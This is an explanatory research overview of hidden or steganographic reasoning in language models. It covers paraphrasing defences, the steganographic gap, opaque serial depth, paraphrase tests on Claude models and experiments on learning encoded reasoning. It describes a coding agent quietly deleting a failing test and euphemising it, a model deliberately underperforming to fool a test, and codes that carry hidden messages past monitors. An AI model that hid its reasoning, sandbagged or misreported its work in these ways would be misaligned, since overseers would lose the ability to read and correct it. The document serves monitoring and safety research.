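| "Employment" or "job" | 100% (1 bit) | 84% (0.37) | 38% (0.04) |
| Active or passive voice | 100% (1 bit) | 50% (0) | 52% (0) |

The adapted prompt removed only the code based on active and passive voice. It tells the paraphraser to keep the original's exact structure, which probably explains why the codes based on capitals and lists survived. The aggressive prompt worked much better but damaged the content of some summaries. Two other codes, based on what the summaries claimed about the applicant, survived both prompts almost intact.

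These codes are much cruder than the town name NNOLMH. A developer could remove them with a few lines of formatting software, but would have to think of them first. A paraphraser's leak rate depends on its instructions as well as its ability, and with the same prompt it can erase one code completely and leave another intact.

### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

At roughly four characters per token, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes long. If 3 bits per kilobyte survive the paraphrase, the whole chain could carry 120 hidden bits. In the sycophancy experiment, the hidden step was one of 18 election years, which takes a little over 4 bits to encode, so the chain could carry nearly 30 such steps. A chain of 100,000 tokens could carry ten times as many.

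For hidden reasoning, however, the total amount of hidden information that survives matters less than how much the model can pass from one step to the next. If the paraphraser rewrites the reasoning only once, at the end, the 120-bit limit applies to what reaches the answer but not to the hidden reasoning before it.

If the paraphraser rewrites every 200 tokens, about 120 bits still survive in total, but each segment can pass on only about 2.4 of them. A nine-digit number takes 30 bits, so a model that has secretly worked one out would need about a dozen segments to pass it on. It would also have to work out the number again in every segment, because each rewrite erases most of it. A 200-token segment is about as long as the answers in the 2023 test, so the measured rate should apply reasonably well, at least as far as length is concerned.

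Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for reasoning with large intermediate results, but it is less convincing when those results are small. A coin's state is one bit, so a model could track Skaf and colleagues' coin flips through a leak of 2.4 bits per segment.

The limit helps least with messages between models, where the total amount of hidden information matters. With a single bit, a model can signal to another copy of itself whether to go ahead with something they would both do under the same conditions. Repeated rewriting slows hidden reasoning, but it doesn't make a 120-bit leak harmless if a recipient is waiting to read it.

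### Hand-built and learned codes

The capacity of a channel is the most information that any code could get through it. Roger and Greenblatt measured how much got through with only six codes, so a better code could exceed 3 bits per kilobyte. They estimate that Llama-2's answers to the mathematics problems have an average entropy of about 521 bits, which measures how much the wording can vary. A code that used even a twentieth of that entropy would carry 26 bits per answer.

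The researchers give several reasons why their codes may nevertheless be stronger than anything a model would learn. Some of the codes rely on hash functions or on generating long stretches of extra text, which a model couldn't do in a single pass through its layers. The encoder and decoder also agree on the scheme in advance, including any secret numbers used to set up a watermark. People can spend hundreds of hours refining a code, and developers could keep the most useful results out of the training data.

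Two models that have never exchanged messages would have difficulty using a hidden encoding, because they have to agree on it in advance. This is much less of an obstacle for a model that hides information in its own reasoning, because the same weights write the text and read it a moment later. A habit learned in training would let the model both encode and decode the information.

Their hand-built codes could also be weaker than learned ones. Roger and Greenblatt worry that a model might, after extensive reinforcement learning, exploit irregularities of language that people haven't noticed and would find hard to draw out of the model. More human work on hand-built codes can't rule this out.

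*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) gives some support to this worry. In its experiment, models got messages past a paraphraser using codes they had developed during training, without being given a codebook. Anwar and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that codes can resist paraphrasing. A paraphraser may therefore block every code its developers can think of and still miss one that a model learns in training. The experiment doesn't show how many bits a learned code would carry in an ordinary chain of thought.

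### Comparing the intended reader with an outside reader

The capacity test works only if the tester knows the hidden message, but a developer inspecting a real chain of thought doesn't know whether it contains one. Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much more a text helps its intended reader than an outsider, which doesn't require knowing the message.

They call the intended reader the Receiver. For a chain of thought, this is the model that wrote it. The outside reader, or Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code. Both answer the same questions, first without the text and then with it. The improvement in each reader's score is the information in the text that this reader can use. Writing I_R for the Receiver's improvement and I_S for the Sentinel's, the steganographic gap is

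gap = I_R − I_S

Dividing the gap, I_R − I_S, by I_R gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_S/I_R. When positive, it is the share of the text's usefulness that the outsider can't access.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on the coin task with three models. The first reasoned in plain words, the second had learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The third model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the second model's accuracy by 37 points, a normalised gap of 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. It barely raised the first model's accuracy, and the gap was 0.92.

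This measures how much the hidden information helps to answer the questions, rather than how many bits are hidden. One bit that settles the answer can produce a large gap, and unrelated information produces none, even if it runs to thousands of bits. The measure suits an overseer who cares about particular dangers, but the overseer has to choose questions that the hidden information would help to answer. It also misses information that the model uses only after the test.

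Decoding rates can overstate how much of a code survives a paraphrase, and the gap can correct for this. In the loan experiment, the decoder was still 74% accurate on summaries with numbered or dashed lists after aggressive paraphrasing, but an applicant's finances alone predict about 70% of the decisions. The paraphraser had removed most of the code, since the decoder's lead over a Sentinel that could read the finances but not the code fell from 34 percentage points to 8.

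A poor Sentinel can make the gap look larger than it is. On summaries with capitalised or lower-case headings, the Sentinel was right only 48% of the time because it wasn't used to their style. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, it reached 65%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and used other models to look for a secret in its reasoning. After 6,000 training examples, GPT-5 got nothing useful out of the text, so its gap was 1.0, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary GPT-4.1. GPT-5 often returned an empty response, perhaps because its safety training discouraged it from handling text that looked encoded, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean it found the cipher harder.

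The test can also miss hidden information. A model that knows about the test could deliberately do badly as the Receiver, which would shrink the gap and make its reasoning seem to contain nothing hidden. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do well, because the model would have to match the performance of a Sentinel whose identity the tester can keep secret.

### A paraphraser trained to reveal the code

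Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser. They wanted it to close the gap by translating the code into plain language, so that the Sentinel catches up with the Receiver. A paraphraser can also close the gap by destroying the code, so that the Receiver loses its advantage.

They took a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained it by reinforcement learning to rewrite the four-word model's reasoning about coins. Its instructions warned that the text might contain codewords. For each rewrite, the reward was the sum of three parts:

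- minus the steganographic gap, measured on the rewritten text
- a penalty of 1 if the Receiver had been right with the original text and was wrong with the rewrite
- a penalty of 1 if the output was in the wrong format

Suppose neither reader can answer without the text, and the Receiver can answer with it. If the paraphraser copies "Sun", the Receiver gets the answer right and the Sentinel doesn't, so the gap is 1 and the reward is −1. If it deletes the reasoning, both readers fail and the gap disappears, but the paraphraser is penalized for spoiling the Receiver's answer. If it writes "heads" in place of "Sun", both readers succeed and the paraphraser's reward isn't reduced.

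The paraphraser trained to close the gap nearly eliminated it. The Sentinel gained much more from the rewritten reasoning than from the original, and the Receiver's performance held up. A comparison paraphraser, trained with the same penalties but no reward for closing the gap, didn't make the text much more useful to the Sentinel. This fits the suspicion that an ordinary paraphraser will often mistake a codeword for an innocent label and copy it.

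A paraphraser that translates codes would help a monitor more than one that erases them, because the monitor could read the reasoning model's actual reasoning. But it would do less to discourage the model from using codes, since the model loses no reward when the paraphraser translates its code correctly.

The test was also favourable to the paraphraser, because it used a single toy task and a code of four words that the paraphraser saw throughout its training. The reasoning model's code could change during a long run of reinforcement learning, and a frozen paraphraser might then stop recognising it. A developer who retrained the paraphraser would need a reward that doesn't teach it to pass the new code along.

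## What paraphrasing cannot remove

A perfect paraphraser would erase everything hidden in the wording but keep everything in the meaning, including anything hidden there. Let m be the meaning of the reasoning z that a model writes for a task x. The entropy of the text, in bits, has two parts:

H(z | x) = H(m | x) + H(z | m, x)

The last term measures the freedom to word one meaning in different ways, which a perfect paraphraser removes by choosing the words afresh. H(m | x) measures the freedom to say different things about the same task. A rewrite that keeps the meaning does not remove this freedom. If sixteen examples would illustrate a point equally well, the choice among them can carry 4 bits through any number of rewrites. The town name NNOLMH, which survived paraphrasing in the 2023 tests, was such a choice.

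### Choices the paraphraser can't remake

Real paraphrasers also keep things that they could in principle change. Roger and Greenblatt attribute this to the paraphraser being weaker than the model whose text it rewrites, and they distinguish limits on what it can generate from limits on what it can understand.

A paraphraser may understand a choice but be unable to generate an alternative. If a model explains an abstract idea with an unusual example, a weaker paraphraser may follow the example but be unable to think of another that works. Roger and Greenblatt give a more extreme case, a large prime number in a cryptographic program. The paraphraser might recognise that the number could hide information, but it can't produce another large prime. Ordinary software could generate a new prime for it, but no such tool exists for generating new examples.

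A paraphraser may be unable to remove an encoding if it can't determine which changes are safe. For example, if a program calls two functions one after the other, swapping the calls may make no difference or may break the program, depending on code elsewhere. The paraphraser may therefore have to keep the original order, even if it detects that the order might carry hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt warn that code and scientific papers might be harder to paraphrase than the answers they tested.

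They suggest dealing with both limits by restricting what the first model writes. An evaluator could penalise it for using anything but the standard example of a phenomenon, such as the first one on its Wikipedia page, or for using a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could leave fewer optional choices, for instance by fixing the order of calls that would work in either order. All these measures lower H(m | x), so there is less for the paraphraser to miss.

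Requiring standard choices suits finished code better than reasoning, because penalties on the reasoning text can themselves encourage hidden codes. Standard choices can also be worse, since a model looking for a new proof may need an example that isn't on Wikipedia.

### Encodings carried by the meaning

Even a paraphraser as capable as the reasoning model would preserve information encoded in the model's choice of claims or approach, because changing those would change the meaning of the text. *Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing failed to remove information carried by what a model chose to do in every case where the researchers could measure it. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) reports that, across four open-weight models, messages carried by the content of the reasoning survived a standard paraphrase more often than messages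 carried by keywords. The researchers set up the encodings in both papers, so the results show that such encodings can survive paraphrasing, but not that models discover them on their own.

Krzyzanowski and colleagues propose having a trusted model make the arbitrary choices. A small, trusted model writes the first few words of each new step, and the stronger, untrusted model continues from there. Those words largely determine which approach the step takes, and they can't depend on the hidden message because the small model hasn't seen it. In a synthetic mathematics test with a known code, the protocol cut the channel capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, with task accuracy at 0.96. The evidence is much weaker for the language models they had trained to hide messages, where they claim only that the protocol introduced some errors into the messages and slightly reduced accuracy.

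The protocol also depends on the choices being arbitrary. On a hard problem, choosing the approach may be the part that needs the stronger model, and a small model may choose one that doesn't work.

A developer can also tell the paraphraser which feature of the reasoning to flatten. When Zhou and May did this with three of their models on a set of science questions, the share of messages that came through complete fell from 89–99% to 20–41%. They knew which feature to target, but a developer facing an unknown encoding would have to guess, and flattening every feature that might carry information would also remove useful reasoning.

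Fabien Roger, who ran Anthropic's paraphrase experiment, has said that encodings of this kind worry him because paraphrasing would not remove them. He guessed that they were as rare in models from 2025 as encodings in the wording. Experiments that compare original reasoning with paraphrases can't test this guess, because they can't detect what the paraphrases preserve.

### Euphemism and rationalisation

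A model can also mislead a reader in plain language. Suppose a coding agent can't get a test to pass. It writes that it will concentrate on the tests that reflect the core requirements, and then deletes the failing one. A paraphraser might faithfully rewrite that statement as "I will focus on the most important tests." The rewrite would still omit the deletion because the original never mentioned it.

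Paraphrasing also cannot remove rationalisation, in which the stated reasons may have little to do with the result. A model that is strongly inclined towards some answer can write a defensible argument for it. Rewording that argument leaves the inclination in place, because it comes from the model's training and the prompt. Rationalising seems easier to learn than a code, because models learn from human writing, which is full of people giving presentable reasons for what they wanted to do anyway.

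Anwar and colleagues trained a model whose loan summaries favoured or disfavoured applicants by nationality through their tone, without naming the nationality. A model without this training that read the summaries predicted the loan decisions as well as the trained one did. Both were right 88% of the time, compared with about 70% for a rule based on the applicants' finances. But neither could tell the applicants' nationality from the summaries. A monitor could therefore tell whether a summary favoured an applicant, but not why.

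The best way to handle euphemistic reasoning is probably to check it against the model's actions. A monitor that sees those actions can detect a deleted test even if the reasoning describes the deletion mildly. A developer could also ask the paraphraser to restate everything bluntly, but a rewrite that adds an admission missing from the original is no longer a paraphrase, and the admission may be false.

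Random rewriting can make euphemism worse if the reward depends on a monitor that reads the rewritten text. Suppose the model openly plans a shortcut, and the monitor flags 95 out of 100 rewrites of the plan. The other five sound harmless by chance, so in those cases the shortcut is rewarded and training reinforces the reasoning behind it. Over many episodes, this favours reasoning whose rewrites tend to sound harmless. Keeping the monitor's output out of the reward avoids the problem.

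### Encodings that adapt to a known paraphraser

A hidden code that fails against a paraphraser at the start of training may work by the end, because the reasoning model can adapt while the paraphraser stays frozen.

Training could therefore produce a hidden encoding even when the average leak is low. Suppose a model could use a thousand habits of phrasing, and the paraphraser preserves only ten. A tester who tried a few at random would probably find nothing. Training could still reinforce one of the ten, because only those habits affect the reward.

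Some systems appear to have developed hidden codes that nobody designed. *Steganography in Large Language Models*, a companion to *Hidden in Plain Text*, in which models got messages past a paraphraser, claims the first demonstration that robust hidden collusion between language models can arise indirectly from optimisation pressure. Roger and Greenblatt cite an older case, CycleGAN, a system that converts images from one style to another and back. It learned to hide details of the original in the converted image to reconstruct the original more accurately. CycleGAN had an advantage over a model facing a frozen paraphraser because gradients passed through the whole system, so training could directly adjust how it hid the details.

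A test early in training could also miss a code that appears later. Anwar and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the loan experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues, the model first used signals that any reader could pick up. It switched to private signals, which gave it an advantage over an outside reader, only after much more training.

A developer could switch among several paraphrasers at random, so that a code can't depend on the quirks of one. Zhou and May's results suggest that the choice of paraphraser has a large effect, but in an unpredictable direction. When they replaced each model's own paraphraser with the same outside model, the share of complete messages recovered on mathematics problems fell by 38 percentage points for one model and rose by 29 for another. Switching paraphrasers also wouldn't remove encodings that every faithful paraphraser preserves. If paraphrasing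 removes the benefit of hiding codes in the wording, training might favour codes in the meaning instead, although no experiment has tested this.

### Computation that never reaches the text

A paraphraser can't remove the reasoning a model does inside the network between reading one token and writing the next. It also preserves any benefit from simply writing more tokens, if the paraphrase is about as long as the original.

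Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes one or two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another however many run in parallel. Because different circuits can compute the same function f, they take the shallowest:

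depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of a computation between points where it produces something people can read, such as a token of text. The definition limits the size of the circuits used to measure depth, since otherwise a gigantic lookup table could make a deep computation look shallow.

They illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds the four products in two rounds of pairwise addition, and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9.

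Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. At the maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they examined and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the smallest is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the text therefore adds only 8 to the bound on the hidden chain of steps, though it lets the model do more in parallel.

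Other designs behave very differently. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each activation vector, and T_cot is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| Standard Transformer with written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network that passes an internal state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning in vectors instead of words | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) |
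| Memory that stores activations between queries | no limit set by L, T and D |

In the last three designs, information can bypass the text. Rewriting the words then removes little of it, because the model can continue from its internal state. Even a standard Transformer usually stores the activations from text it has already processed, so after a rewrite the software has to discard them and recompute them from the new text.

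Opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) sets a permissive rule. Text counts as readable if the model learned to produce it from human-understandable material, nobody has added tokens that lack a human-understandable meaning, and nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Text still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the chain of thought illegible, so a developer can calculate the depth before training starts.

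The same rule means that the measure does not account for codes in the text, which could extend hidden computation far beyond the calculated depth. Paraphrasing and low depth therefore complement each other, because low depth limits what the model can work out between readable points and paraphrasing makes it harder to secretly carry the result past those points.

For a standard Transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

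L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. If the same model reasoned in vectors for 1,000 steps, the figure would be about 4.9 million. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

The question became practical in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) relayed a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers repeatedly before writing each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the reporting. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would rule out anything like reasoning in vectors for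 thousands of steps. But Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, which Sheffield and colleagues think may have been shallower than GPT-4. They also note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', though the cause is unclear.

A model's depth shows how long a hidden chain of steps could be, but it doesn't measure how much the model can do with those steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 reached the ceiling on 4. A model can improve in this way by using the same depth better, so developers need to test what it can do without written reasoning as well as calculate its depth. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and report their models' depth, which would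 at least reveal a move to designs where most of the reasoning happens outside the text.

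## Whether current models rely on hidden encodings

Researchers can also use a paraphraser to test whether a model relies on a hidden code. If the model solves problems as well with reworded reasoning as with its own, it didn't need anything hidden in the original wording. If it does worse, a code is one possible explanation, but the rewording may have damaged the reasoning. In tests on mathematics, two Claude models did as well or nearly as well with paraphrased reasoning. Attempts to teach models steganographic reasoning suggest that it is hard to learn, except where a task offers many arbitrary choices. Paraphrasing would leave a code carried by such choices intact, so the tests on Claude could not have detected one.

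### What the test can detect

Other methods look for hidden codes in the text itself. Statistical detectors compare it with samples of innocent text, and a language model judge checks it for anything suspicious or illegible. A paraphrase test instead measures how much the wording contributes to the model's performance. Anwar and colleagues, who compare these methods, explain that the test therefore needs no samples of innocent reasoning and can detect even a code whose text is statistically identical to innocent text. If a paraphraser replaced the odd words in a passage like the one from o3 and accuracy stayed the same, the test would also show that the model did not need those words to reach its answers. However, the test misses codes that survive paraphrasing, which the other two methods can in principle detect.

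Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran what seems to be the first such test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They worried that this training might have led the model to encode information in its phrasing, by favouring short answers or discouraging some kinds of reasoning. To check, they had a language model reword the beginning of each chain of thought, then had the original model write the rest. Performance on eight sets of multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. They also found that replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain over answering directly, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from having more tokens to compute over.

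The test could find a code only where the reasoning was useful. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, the set of algebra problems that Roger and Greenblatt also used. It changed accuracy by less than 5 points on the other seven sets, and lowered it on one of them, so most of the evidence comes from AQuA. The chains of thought averaged only four sentences, and the model predates the reinforcement learning used to train today's reasoning models.

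### The test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (March 2025), Fabien Roger of Anthropic tested a model trained that way, an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved during development). He fine-tuned two copies of its base model (the version before reinforcement learning), one on the checkpoint's 10,000 original solutions and the other on the rewrites. Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, writing their own reasoning without a paraphraser.

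Fine-tuning makes the rewritten style familiar before the test begins, which avoids the distraction of paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it works.

The two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 problems, with one attempt at each. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. All four scored much lower than the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but whether they had learned from originals or rewrites again made little difference. This helps rule out the possibility that the strong base model was good enough at mathematics to make up for whatever the rewriting had removed.

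Two baselines confirmed that the problems required reasoning. Roger fine-tuned one model to answer without reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did badly. Extra tokens alone were not enough, so the content of the reasoning had to matter.

Two other variations are harder to interpret. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each text in several chunks, using a slightly different prompt, and the models trained on these rewrites scored somewhat lower. Chunked rewriting is less consistent, so it should destroy more of any hidden code, and the drop could be evidence that the original texts contained one. But the scores may also have dropped because inconsistent text is harder to imitate, or because Roger did not discard rewrites whose length differed greatly from the original, which he had done in the main comparison.

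In the other variation, Roger deleted words at random before fine-tuning one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. If the originals contained a fragile code, deleting words should lower accuracy more for them than for the rewrites, which had already lost the original wording. He found no significant difference. He calls this evidence ambiguous, because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text whether or not it contains a code.

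### How strong the evidence is

In discussing the result, Roger made a rough estimate of how much a code could have contributed. Let A_orig be the accuracy after training on the originals, A_para the accuracy after training on the rewrites, and b the share of the code that the rewriting destroyed. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share destroyed, the code's contribution to accuracy is

E = (A_orig − A_para) / b

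Roger would have been very surprised if the rewriting had destroyed less than a fifth of any code, so he set b to 0.2. He estimated that a code contributed at most about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points between the two copies. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points in total, so a code could account for at most about a seventh of the benefit. The gap may also be partly noise, since with 1,500 problems the standard error of each score is at most √(0.25/1500), or 1.3 points. Roger wrote that a gap of 5 points on a future model would worry him very much. By the same formula, a code could then contribute 25 points, or about half of the benefit.

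The assumption of proportionality could be wrong, because a model that signals the same thing several times could lose a fifth of the signals and still read the message. Roger also acknowledged that a small part of the visible reasoning might produce most of the gain in accuracy. In that case, a code could account for more of the reasoning than its effect on the score suggests.

The comparison also assumes that the first copy learns the code from the originals. If it didn't, neither copy would have the code, and they would score the same even if the original model depended on it. Imitation does not always pass a code on, as the failed runs in Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 experiment showed. One way to check would be to run the whole procedure on a model known to use a code and see whether accuracy falls. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports no such check.

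The test also does not show whether a code helped earlier in training. A code might help a model discover good solutions during reinforcement learning, and a fresh copy could then learn from those solutions without the code. The write-up acknowledges this possibility but argues that good performance after paraphrasing would still be surprising, because the code would have to be useful for learning yet unnecessary afterwards.

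Roger chose mathematics because reasoning helps more there than in most other domains. But graders rarely have reason to object to the steps in an algebra problem, so training puts little pressure on a model to hide them. Of the pressures that might produce codes, only length penalties and undirected drift are likely to affect mathematical reasoning much, and the model in this test had a fairly generous length budget. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary training on hard problems had not made this model depend on a code in its wording. It is much weaker evidence about models under strong pressure to be brief, or about reasoning that a monitor would punish. The test also covered only one early checkpoint, and further training could have changed how the finished model reasoned.

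### The test on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the result in the model's February 2026 sabotage risk report. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its ability to solve mathematics problems. Anthropic expects the same result in other domains, because mathematics is among the heavily trained domains that should benefit most from a hidden encoding.

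Anthropic concludes only that if the readable text leaves something out, the model cannot be using it in long step-by-step reasoning. The model would have to do all its thinking about the omitted matter inside the network, which severely limits how complicated that thinking can be. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its thinking, since studies have found many cases in which models leave out unflattering information.

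Meaningless tokens help Claude Opus 4.6 a little, although they did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. When Anthropic replaces the reasoning with a simple sequence such as "1 2 3", the model appears to use the extra computation for work that it can do in parallel. A paraphrase test would not detect this hidden work, but Anthropic considers it much less dangerous than encoded reasoning because almost none of it can build on earlier hidden work.

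Anthropic also argues that it does not train its models in ways that directly reward reasoning for looking a particular way, though it names one indirect influence. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some models far back in this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Any habit inherited this way would concern harmful topics, which a mathematics test does not cover. Training can also depart from what a developer intends, as when a bug exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function.

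The result also does not directly cover text outside the reasoning. Anthropic expects that Claude Opus 4.6 does not generally hide encoded content in its output, but acknowledges having no direct evidence for this. Similar tests on coding or agent work would be more informative than another mathematics test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors' reasoning, and a test on that model could help show whether the wording of its reasoning is part of the cause.

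### Whether models can learn steganographic reasoning

Other experiments test whether models could reason steganographically if they had an incentive to. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, write that nobody has yet observed such reasoning in a production model. They suggest that training may put too little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, that models may have too little control over what they write in it, or that the skill may be hard to learn.

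A March 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. Models can have difficulty even with codes that are not disguised. According to Anwar and colleagues, work that Guo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 shows that models can reason in simple encodings when told to, but do worse as the text they have to generate becomes more complex.

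Karpov tested whether models could hide their working for arithmetic, equation and maze problems inside an answer to a different question. Karpov set the difficulty separately for each model so that it solved nearly all the problems with plain written reasoning and failed most of them without it. The five models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With plain reasoning, they solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and problem type. When they had to hide their working, accuracy fell sharply in every combination.

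Not all of these failures show a lack of ability. Some models attempted the code but got the problem wrong, or wrote text that looked right but decoded to nothing coherent. Others refused or ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, which is weak evidence about what they could do after training that rewarded hidden reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues examined that question by comparing how quickly models learned steganographic messaging, undisguised encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning. For messaging, the prompt supplied the values to hide, but for the other two skills the model had to work them out. The letters that replaced "heads" and "tails" in the coin experiment count here as undisguised encoded reasoning. The researchers switched off the chain of thought and had the models hide the work in their ordinary answers, so that poor control over the chain of thought could not explain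 a failure.

The hidden problem was either to find the remainder when a running total is divided by 2 or 3, or to track a ball as it moves among five cups. A Transformer can compute the remainder in parallel without writing down the steps, so a correct answer there does not prove that the model used hidden text. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model must write down its steps to solve the cup problem once the sequence of moves is long enough.

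Eight leading models first tried the tasks with only instructions and two examples. Several could hide supplied values accurately without alerting a monitor, GPT-5-mini. In steganographic reasoning, a model was almost always either accurate or inconspicuous, but not both. The first few hidden values were correct, and the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first values internally and then only wrote them down, which is messaging rather than steganographic reasoning. In the cup game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when answering directly. Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small gain from such reasoning in 2025, but a replication attempt suggests that the gain probably came from something else.

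The tasks ranked the same way in difficulty under reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, a code to use and reduced its reward when the monitor flagged its answer as suspicious. The model learned messaging within about 100 training steps, but after 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning it got only 69% of the hidden values right, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor was equally strict in both tasks, so the need to look innocent does not explain the difference. The model succeeded almost immediately at encoded reasoning, which required no disguise. When the researchers let the model design its own code, its accuracy on steganographic reasoning stayed just above chance.

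Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so a model might fail because it never discovers the skill. Fine-tuning on correct examples removes this obstacle. The table shows how many steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right. For runs that never reached 95%, it gives the length of the run and the final accuracy. Guessing would give 33% on the running total and 20% on the cup game.

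| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Cup game: messaging | Cup game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not in 19,000 (50%) |
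| Inkling | 1,000 | not in 2,000 (36%) | no run | no run |

When a model learned steganographic reasoning, it needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as for messaging. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Five of the eleven attempts at steganographic reasoning failed, but two of these failures provide little evidence because the researchers stopped Inkling's run and Qwen's cup-game run at twice the number of steps needed for messaging, and every successful run took longer than that.

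Schulz and colleagues suspect that the task is difficult because the model has to read the last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it, and continue a sensible text about something else, all in a single pass through the network. Models can do parts of this easily, and enough fine-tuning sometimes teaches them to do it all at once. The experiments did not test this explanation.

### The exception for arbitrary choices

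One visible task, the knapsack problem, made steganographic reasoning much easier. In this problem, the model looks for the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The researchers had it try a series of arbitrary combinations and report the best. GPT-5.5 managed steganographic reasoning on this task from instructions and examples alone. It tracked a hidden value through 24 steps and gave the correct final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered directly. The other eight models tested on this task failed.

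In reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got every hidden value right after about 20 training steps when it was rewarded for each value separately. When only the final result was rewarded, as is more likely in a real training run, the same model stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. The larger model also learned to record the intermediate values correctly, although they did not affect its reward. The prompt described the code, so the model did not have to invent one, but it learned to use the code as working memory simply because that led to correct answers.

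Schulz and colleagues tested whether the models used the values they had hidden by altering one of them. Beyond the first three or four positions, no successful model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track. The researchers consider this good but inconclusive evidence that the models were reasoning through the hidden text, because altering a value also puts a model in an unfamiliar situation.

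Arbitrary choices probably help because they require no thought for the visible task, which leaves the model free to work on the hidden one. Schulz and colleagues note that records of realistic agent work are full of such choices, including variable names, and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to them. Ordinary software could rename a program's variables, but a faithful paraphraser would keep the combinations in a knapsack answer, so a paraphrase test would probably miss the hidden reasoning in that answer.

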